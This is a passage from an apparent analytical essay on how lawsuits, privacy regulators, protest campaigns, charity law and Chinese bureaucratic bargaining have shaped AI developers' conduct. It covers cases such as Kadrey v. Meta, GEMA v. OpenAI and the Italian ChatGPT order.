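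Anthropic had started buying and scanning millions of printed books early in 2024, months before Bartz sued. According to Alsup's ruling, it had become less keen on pirated books for legal reasons. Authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta by then, so the threat of litigation seems to have changed how Anthropic acquired books.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in San Francisco, decided a case that the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and 11 other authors had brought against Meta. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use of their books to train its Llama models highly transformative, and said the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. Meta won because the authors had offered no real evidence of that harm.

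Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about what counts as market harm. Alsup reasoned that copyright doesn't protect authors from new competitors, and he compared their complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it copied none of their sentences, which lawyers call *market dilution*. He warned that this harm would often make unlicensed training illegal, and he limited his decision to the 13 authors who had sued. If higher courts accept the theory, developers may need licences even for books they have bought.

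The writers suing Meta asked in 2026 for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already reached different conclusions (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). Their remaining claim concerns BitTorrent, the file-sharing system Meta used to download pirated books. BitTorrent users normally upload files to each other as they download, so Meta may have distributed the books as well as copied them. Meta argues that any uploading was an unavoidable part of a fair use. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that a Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent some uploading, which may weaken that argument.

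The authors learned about the script from documents Meta had to hand over. Other documents showed that staff had expressed concern about using pirated books and that the question had reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce the command histories of every server it had used for these downloads. But disclosure depends on the developer's cooperation. In a separate dispute, Meta listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, which a judge called "rather fanciful" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*).

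The fair-use ruling gave Meta no reason to change its training data, but it did not end the litigation. In October 2026, Judge Chhabria took over three more lawsuits by authors against the company, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, Ross Intelligence. The start-up had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments. To train it, Ross used about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Many of the memos were based on *headnotes*, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to judgments on its Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020.

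In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and advertised itself as a direct competitor, and some law firms had switched to it.

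Madigan (2026), who writes for the rights-holders' group Copyright Alliance, reads the decision as a warning to the large AI companies in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court was wrong to treat the headnotes as protected, because there are few ways to state a point of law. Ross's system could only quote existing judgments, whereas a chatbot writes new text. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect other courts to test its reasoning on chatbots soon (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Most of the large AI cases are in California and New York, where the Third Circuit's decisions aren't binding.

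Ross itself had no opportunity to change its training data. It closed in early 2021, four years before a court first ruled that it had infringed copyright, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. In the formula, L and T were enough to close the company while p was still unknown.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, saying they had copied millions of articles to build ChatGPT and that it could reproduce some of them. Other publishers and authors have related claims before the same judge. Both sides have asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. He had not ruled by early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

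The American government supports OpenAI in this case. It has told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). OpenAI had earlier told the White House, in March 2025, that America would lose the AI race to China if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not. A government that accepts this argument has a strategic reason to oppose its own country's publishers. A model that treats the government and its AI companies as one actor would correctly place the government on OpenAI's side, but it would leave out the publishers.

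The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If it is right, OpenAI could keep its models but would have to change how they use the web.

The lawsuit has already affected people who are not parties to it. In 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep users' conversations as evidence, including ones they had deleted, and later told it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

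OpenAI has signed licences with many publishers, including the *Financial Times* and News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*. The *New York Times* lawsuit can't explain all of them, because OpenAI made deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer before the newspaper sued.

### Getty and GEMA

European courts have reached conflicting conclusions about whether a trained model contains copies of the works used to train it. In 2023 Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the system's output, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts at issue. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims. It held that the model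 was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures.

Getty did win a smaller claim for trade mark infringement, because some versions of the software had produced images with its watermark. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, points out that a developer can't pass this kind of liability on to users. Getty has since taken its copyright claim to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

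A week after the High Court's decision, a Munich court took the opposite view in a case against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and songwriters, had sued the company because ChatGPT could repeat the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. It ordered OpenAI to stop and to pay damages. OpenAI said the decision concerned only a limited set of lyrics. Its appeal was still pending in July 2026.

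That month the same Munich court also ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the judges compared a model to a compressed music file, which loses some detail but is still a copy. They also applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and concluded that it was not fair use, partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

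The judgment covers six songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno has to disclose related profits, but that the court has not settled how much it must pay and the decision isn't final. A developer can comply with an order about six songs by filtering its output. Compliance would be much harder for Suno if the ban on training without a licence survives appeal and GEMA extends it to the rest of its catalogue. The European Union's highest court may settle part of the wider question. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*).

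### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Copyright protects authors and publishers, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data a company uses. A company needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs people's privacy. Regulators can order a company to stop using the data and fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

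At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for using the data in training, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later. It did not have to retrain its model, but before the service returned it published more information, asked users to confirm their age, and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training.

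The order changed OpenAI's conduct faster than any of the copyright cases, probably because it closed a whole national market at once. The later fine had much less effect. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, about a day and a half of the company's reported revenue that year, and told it to run a public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the penalty while OpenAI appealed, and annulled it in March 2026.

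### Noyb's complaints and Meta's pause

Noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has used the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate to challenge OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the error. In March 2025 it supported a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model.

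A legal requirement of accuracy could severely constrain developers. If they had to remove every false statement about a person from a model, they might have to retrain it repeatedly. Neither complaint has had that result.

Noyb had more effect on Meta, which planned to start training AI on European users' public posts on 26 June 2024. The group complained to regulators in 11 countries. On 14 June Meta agreed to pause the plan at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises it in the European Union. Meta went ahead on 27 May 2025, 11 months later than planned, with clearer notices and a simpler objection form.

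On 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request for an urgent injunction against the resumption. After a preliminary examination, the judges held that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the data. They took into account that Meta was using only adults' public posts, had taken steps to make individuals harder to identify, and let people object. Noyb had separately threatened a class action, calculating that damages of €500 for each of about 400 million users would come to €200 billion. Meta went ahead, although even a 1 per cent chance of losing that much would be an expected cost of €2 billion.

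The pause shows that a small organisation can delay a very large developer. It didn't stop Meta from training models on other data in the meantime, and Europeans bore some of the consequences. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable models in the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation.

After the Irish regulator took Elon Musk's company X to court in August 2024, X agreed never to train its Grok chatbot on European users' posts from the previous three months.

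### Payouts compared with revenue

Anthropic's settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case. When Anthropic agreed to it, the company's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year, and the settlement came to 30 per cent of that. Revenue has since grown so much that the settlement equals only about 17 days of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. A developer that expects to grow this quickly has an incentive to copy first and pay later, because the same bill will be a much smaller share of its revenue by the time it is due.

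Damages also have a limited effect on a race because a developer that has already copied the books owes the same sum whether it builds its next model carefully or quickly. Only the expectation of future damages can change its next decision, and it can avoid many of those damages by buying books.

### Changes in data and licensing

There is better evidence that litigation has changed where data comes from, most clearly in music. In October 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio, an AI music company, which immediately stopped users from downloading the songs they made. A month later Warner Music settled with Suno, another AI music company, which agreed to restrict downloads and to replace its existing models with licensed ones during 2026.

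Text licences are harder to interpret. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 per book for three years' use in training. That was more than Anthropic later paid per pirated book, although no court had yet ruled that a developer needed a licence. The company may have wanted protection from lawsuits, but licences also provide clean files and current material.

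Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that, within about a year, website owners had barred AI crawlers from roughly 5 per cent of one widely used collection of web text, and from more than a quarter of the text from its most important sources. These restrictions are usually only written requests. To the extent that developers respect them, they favour those who copied the web earlier.

### Do settlements favour the richest developers?

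Critics of large settlements argue that the settlements protect the leading companies from competition. Suppose licences for a good training library cost $300 million a year. A company with revenue of $30 billion would spend 1 per cent of it on licences, while a company with revenue of $300 million would spend all of it. Statutory damages have a similar effect because they depend on the number of works copied, not the size of the company. Even at the minimum rate, damages for the books in Anthropic's case would have been $362 million, enough to bankrupt most start-ups, and Ross closed even though no damages had been awarded against it.

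This argument is strong for companies that train large models from scratch, but it has limits. Alsup's ruling lets a small developer buy and scan books without a licence. Many start-ups build on models that others have trained. And a company worth $20 million can't lose more than $20 million, so the threat of a billion-dollar judgment may deter its founders less than it would deter Google. Data-protection fines are also less regressive, since the GDPR's main limit rises with revenue.

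A race might be safer with fewer developers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two hostile teams run a lower risk of disaster than five. But the developers that survived the lawsuits would be those with the most money, and they might not be the most careful.

### Who sues, and what they want

Most of the leading plaintiffs are large organisations. The *New York Times* spent $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024 alone, more than almost any individual author could afford. Music publishers brought most of the new American AI copyright cases in August 2026 (Kim, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026*, 2026). American record companies and music publishers also backed Thomson Reuters (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026) and have intervened in the OpenAI case (Cooke, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle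 with newspapers*, 2026). The class action against Anthropic was an exception because three authors started it, though publishers share the money.

Creators disagree with one another, so a model that treats "copyright owners" as a single player would misrepresent them. For example, a composer, a comedian and the American Library Association filed briefs supporting OpenAI.

Many of these plaintiffs would accept payment rather than insist that a developer stop. The *Times* licensed its articles to Amazon for AI training in 2025, reportedly for at least $20 million a year. Thomson Reuters trains its own AI on the headnotes it stopped Ross from using. Before it sued OpenAI, GEMA proposed a licence that would give its members 30 per cent of an AI music company's net income. Like the union in the introductory example, these plaintiffs can drop their objection if they are paid enough, and the developer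 can then go as fast as before. Copyright law gives them little reason to ask for more caution, because the amount a developer owes them doesn't depend on whether it runs safety tests.

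## Protest movements and campaign organisations

Most protesters, unlike copyright owners, cannot sue a developer, and they have no vote or contract that binds it. They try to influence people who have power over it. They can draw public attention to AI so that politicians are afraid to ignore it. They can damage the reputation a developer needs to hire and raise money, or persuade its customers to leave. They can also give legislators a draft bill or press regulators to use existing powers. A modeller could represent these effects as a penalty for developing AI quickly, but campaigners choose when to impose it and on whom.

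### Marches for a pause

PauseAI, a volunteer organisation founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Only two people attended its first British protest, held that year, according to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people marching past AI companies' London offices in February 2026. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that a November rally drew around 1,000 people and that hundreds joined a separate march led by the climate group Extinction Rebellion two weeks later.

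American protests have been smaller. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). In October a new nonprofit, Irreplaceable, organised a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

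Support for PauseAI's British branch jumped in September 2026. *The anti-AI uprising is here* (Bright, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had said people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. There were also reports of AI agents hacking companies. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, Foot reports. On the day PauseAI protested outside Downing Street, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union conference that the government needed to heed such warnings. The protest probably didn't prompt her speech, since both followed the same news.

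PauseAI asks chief executives to say publicly that they would pause if every other developer did so under independent monitoring. Before the February march, it was already claiming one success, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had told an interviewer in January that he would support such a pause. A company gives up little by making this promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, it could make the promise sincerely and still go fast, though in a stag hunt the promise might help to reassure a rival.

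In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. McKay notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* (2026) that none of the three steps Amodei proposed would slow development much on its own. Amodei cited the risks of AI as his reason, so his statement is weak evidence that the marches worked.

Stop AI, a smaller American group, uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. The blockades attracted publicity but don't seem to have changed OpenAI's plans.

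### Public statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, including Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement showed politicians that the proposal had supporters on both the left and the right, but it didn't stop companies from pursuing superintelligence.

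In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and other signatories declared in a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center also criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally and for lobbying to weaken safety bills.

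The campaign targeted Anthropic's reputation for safety, which the signatories believed helped the company attract investors and staff. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatories by the evening of the initial public offering, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 five days later. About 100 people protested outside the company's offices (Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'*, 2026). Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. Any effect on recruitment would take longer to appear.

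*The MisAnthropic Statement*'s signatories include Nobel laureates, founders of other AI companies and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They agree about Anthropic but not about whether AI should slow down, so a legislator couldn't infer from their signatures which law they would support.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

When OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main AI supplier, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to abandon ChatGPT. On 28 February 2026 Americans uninstalled the app almost four times as often as the day before, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51 per cent (Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, 2026). Claude soon overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, 2026).

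QuitGPT claimed that 2.5 million people had taken part in its ChatGPT boycott. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this figure included people who had only shared posts about it. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so even if all 2.5 million had left, it would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of them.

But the boycott didn't have to be large to matter financially. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month. If about 830,000 subscribers, less than 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, had left for a year, OpenAI would have lost as much revenue as the contract could bring in. Nobody outside the company knows how many paying customers left.

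Within days, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal. He said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. OpenAI kept the contract. Its employees and outside critics were also objecting, so it is unclear how much effect the boycott had on its own.

Boycotters who moved to Claude were still paying a company in the race, but switching could reduce the pressure to go fast if customers reward care. In the first two-company table, suppose customers worth 4 switch from a fast company to a careful rival. Going fast against a careful rival then brings 3 instead of 7, and being careful against a fast one brings 5 instead of 1. Both companies would choose to be careful. This would work only if customers knew which company was more careful and kept rewarding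 it. The boycotters of 2026 were reacting to a military contract, not to the speed of development.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Charity law gave campaigners more power over OpenAI than protest marches could. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later set up a company that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and give the charity shares in the company instead. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge the plan because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets.

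More than 50 charities, unions and community groups, including the San Francisco Foundation, urged California's attorney general to ensure that OpenAI paid full value for its charity's assets and transferred them to a genuinely independent charity. A separate group of former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the existing charity in control.

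In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked to both attorneys general. The parties settled the final terms in October.

| What campaigners wanted | Final terms |
|---|---|
| The charity stays in control | It appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| The charity receives full value for its assets | It got 26 per cent of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough |
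| An independent charity holds the assets | All but one of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board |
| The charity's mission comes before profit | Directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and a committee of the charity can halt a release |

OpenAI's decision to keep the charity in control is some of the best evidence that civil society changed a developer's conduct, because competition gave the company no reason to do so. But the attorneys general might have objected even without the campaign, and Elon Musk was suing to stop the restructuring. The campaign also didn't slow OpenAI down, and the new structure made it easier to raise money by removing limits on investors' profits.

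OpenAI responded to its critics as a player in a bargaining model would. In 2025 it used the Musk lawsuit to demand documents from at least seven nonprofit groups, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Some of the groups called this intimidation. A small charity may hesitate to campaign again if answering such a demand costs a large part of its budget.

### Attacks and public support

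In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect. The suspect had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction, according to *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026). Two days later police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near the house, though it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

Nobody seems to have measured how the attacks affected support for restraining AI. Research on other movements suggests that violence usually reduces support. Omar Wasow found in 2020 that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans. But Ryan Enos and colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on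 public schools.

A movement's radical members may also make its moderates look more reasonable. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics by one group could increase support for a more moderate group with the same cause. Moderates benefit only if people can tell the groups apart, which may be hard when both warn of extinction. These studies concern riots, protests and organised groups, so they may not apply to an attack by one person.

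### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is a better test of whether a movement can restrain a technology that rival states value. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. That November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year.

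In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf concluded that protest could push a reluctant American government into arms control talks by creating electoral pressure, changing coalitions in Congress and giving officials ideas to use in internal arguments. President Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 with little interest in negotiating, but opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982. In 1983 moderate members of Congress made their support for the new MX missile conditional on a more flexible negotiating position. Protesters had made it riskier for those members to support the missile without getting something in return.

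Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) uses archives and interviews as evidence of what officials thought about the antinuclear movement. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner the administration had feared that the movement would undermine its weapons programme and Reagan's re-election.

The main rival explanation is that the important changes happened in Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, years after the freeze campaign had peaked and two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons, and his supporters credit his military build-up with getting the Soviet Union to negotiate. Wittner replies that Western peace campaigners influenced Gorbachev too. The case that the movement had an effect is therefore stronger for the opening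 of talks than for the treaty. The movement didn't win a freeze, and Reagan was re-elected in a landslide.

Like PauseAI, the nuclear freeze campaign asked rivals to stop together. But Congress funded the American missiles and could refuse to keep funding them, whereas private investors and customers pay for most AI development. AI also has everyday users who would miss new models, and nuclear weapons had no such users.

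### Genetically modified crops

European campaigners won more against genetically modified (GM) crops. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and it has allowed little cultivation since.

Rachel Schurman and William Munro explain in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) how activists used supermarkets to put pressure on seed companies. British chains sold many products under their own names and competed for shoppers' trust. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger rivals soon did the same. American campaigners opposed the same crops but got much less response from food companies, which suggests that the crops alone can't explain what happened in Europe.

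But European shoppers had other reasons to be suspicious. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assurances that it was safe. The new crops also offered shoppers no obvious benefit. Some economists also argue that European pesticide makers had little reason to fight for a technology that American companies led, and that some farmers welcomed a barrier to imports. These conditions probably helped the campaign succeed, but they don't explain why supermarkets acted when they did.

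European governments didn't think that losing a race to grow genetically modified (GM) soya would let a rival dominate them. Shoppers could also buy similar products without GM ingredients at little extra cost, whereas avoiding AI would mean giving up something many people find useful. Campaigners might copy the supermarket strategy for AI in toys or schools, where buyers can choose a version without it. The strategy would be much harder to use against a laboratory with military customers. Europe's restrictions also didn't stop the technology elsewhere, and by 2019 farmers worldwide were planting about 190 million hectares of GM crops.

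### Members, experts and donors

AI campaigns have very different claims to represent the public. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include American unions for teachers and performers as well as AI safety groups. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union and a youth climate movement among its partners. Union members can vote out their leaders but may never have voted on an AI declaration. PauseAI is far smaller. By its own count, it has more than 100 volunteers and 2,000 online forum members. Its British branch cost about £100,000 a year to run in early 2026.

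Experts run the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, and neither organisation answers to a mass membership. A single donor, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, gave the institute assets worth about $665 million in 2021. Large audiences can make such organisations look like mass movements. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises a petition led by online creators with more than 300 million subscribers, but people who subscribe to a science channel don't necessarily support a slowdown. The Center for AI Safety delivers the signatures to legislators.

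An expert group can still express a widely held view. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want more careful development. Trippenbach and colleagues say that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when an issue has low public salience, as AI still does. If so, a few well-funded experts may be most influential while the public is paying little attention. Legislators risk criticism if they ignore these experts, but if they ignore a large union they also risk losing its members' votes and volunteer work.

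A modeller therefore needs to know who could call a campaign off. If a few donors pay for it, they can end it by withdrawing their money. Members of a mass organisation can reject a deal that their leaders accept, as legislatures can in Putnam's two-level game. In the OpenAI case, charities and experts pressed two elected officials, and most Californians had no part in it. The freeze campaign also began with an expert, but millions of people then voted for its proposal, so it is much more accurate to say the public acted there.

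Pull the Plug is a British group that helped organise the 2026 London marches. Its *About Us* page describes its founders as a small group of ordinary people. The group wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. The assemblies would hear from experts before deciding, and they might not choose the restrictions that the campaigners want.

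## China as a single actor, and the groups inside it

When campaigners in Britain or the United States ask for slower AI development, opponents often reply that China would carry on regardless. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, disputes this reply and estimates that it ends about half of all American arguments over AI policy. The reply assumes that China has one aim, that its government directs its companies towards it, and that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down.

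Influential writing on AI often takes these assumptions for granted. Aschenbrenner imagines the Chinese Communist Party recognising the importance of AGI and then mobilising for the race, which treats an organisation with about 100 million members as a single actor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner, Amodei and others on the idea that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. In Aschenbrenner's version, China is one contender, whichever Chinese company or agency builds it first. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that "we need to make CHINA properly scared".

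China's published plans give a less certain picture of its aims. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ plan, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore paths to general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. Executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba want to build AGI, but some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to it. The public plans don't rule out a secret project, but the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence needs separate evidence.

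### Bargaining inside an authoritarian state

Political scientists who study China offer *fragmented authoritarianism* as an alternative to the single-actor view. *Policy Making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988) examined decisions about energy, including the Three Gorges dam, and found that agencies and provinces bargained over them for years. Authority below the very top is divided among bodies that often can't give each other orders (Lieberthal and Lampton, *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, 1992). For example, a ministry has the same rank as a province, so it has to negotiate with the province.

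A new policy may therefore need the consent of several bodies, and officials revise it until enough of them accept it. Economic reforms in the 1980s strengthened this bargaining because provinces and agencies could raise more of their own money, and leaders punished officials less often for backing a proposal that lost.

Lieberthal and Lampton note that the theory rests mostly on research in economic agencies, where foreign scholars could interview officials, and much less on research into the army or the police. It began as a theory about officials. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, describes how Andrew Mertha extended it in 2009 to outsiders such as journalists and non-governmental organisations.

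### How China wrote its AI rules

Both officials and outsiders helped shape China's early AI rules. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that President Xi Jinping had set general priorities for AI but didn't appear to manage the details the way he had managed those of the zero-Covid policy. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, follows the first set of rules, on algorithms that choose what people see online, from the original complaint to the final text.

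In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his popular news app, Toutiao, didn't need an editor-in-chief. Party newspapers attacked the app over control of the news, and in 2018 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), made app stores block downloads for three weeks. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms. A think tank under the industry ministry led the work, and companies and academics joined its workshops. The party's Central Committee called for rules in December 2020, and the CAC published a draft in August 2021.

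By then the draft also covered delivery riders, whose work was unrelated to news. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* had reported that delivery apps set deadlines so tight that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on years of research by sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and caused a public outcry. The CAC's draft required platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted this clause.

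The final text, signed in December 2021, added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair business practices. Sheehan thinks the clause probably came from the market regulator, which co-signed the final version and was already pursuing large technology companies.

Companies influenced the next set of rules, on AI-generated media. Officials had been discussing "deepfakes", but in 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed the more neutral term "deep synthesis". The CAC adopted the term in its 2022 rules. The change may have partly backfired, because Tencent's definition included many harmless uses of AI and the final rules covered those too.

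In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI. Scholars and companies argued publicly that parts of the draft were impossible to meet, and the final version, which came out in July, was much less strict.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other bodies, including the planning agency and the science and industry ministries |
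| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Research that isn't offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| After a prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline |

Bargaining can explain these changes, since several of the new signatories are responsible for economic growth. But a single leader who wanted both censorship and growth might have chosen the same compromise. The delivery riders' clause is better evidence that outsiders mattered, because people who worked on the draft said the magazine article led to the clause. Neither case shows that outsiders could slow the development of the most advanced models, which these rules barely touched. Sheehan's account also ends before AI became so central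 to relations with the United States, and top leaders may have taken more direct control since.

### Riders, drivers and dismissed employees

Chinese workers can't organise as the Hollywood writers did, because the only legal trade union federation answers to the Communist Party. Sheehan reports that police often detained the leaders of delivery riders' strikes. At the same time, the government wrote rules to deal with the conditions that had angered the public. In a model, officials would respond to the risk of unrest but refuse to bargain with the people who might cause it.

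Taxi drivers in Wuhan had less success than the riders. In mid-2024 a local taxi company asked the city to restrict Baidu's driverless taxis, which charged much less than ordinary cabs. The taxi company said four of its 159 cars had gone off the road since April because of low earnings. The complaint drew national attention, but Baidu expanded its service.

Individual employees have won cases against dismissal. In December 2025 Beijing officials publicised an arbitration ruling for a man whose employer had replaced his map-data work with AI. Chinese law lets employers end a contract after a major change in circumstances, but the arbitrators held that adopting AI was the employer's own choice. In 2026 a Hangzhou court ruled for a technology worker whose tasks had been taken over by AI. He had lost his job after refusing a pay cut from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month.

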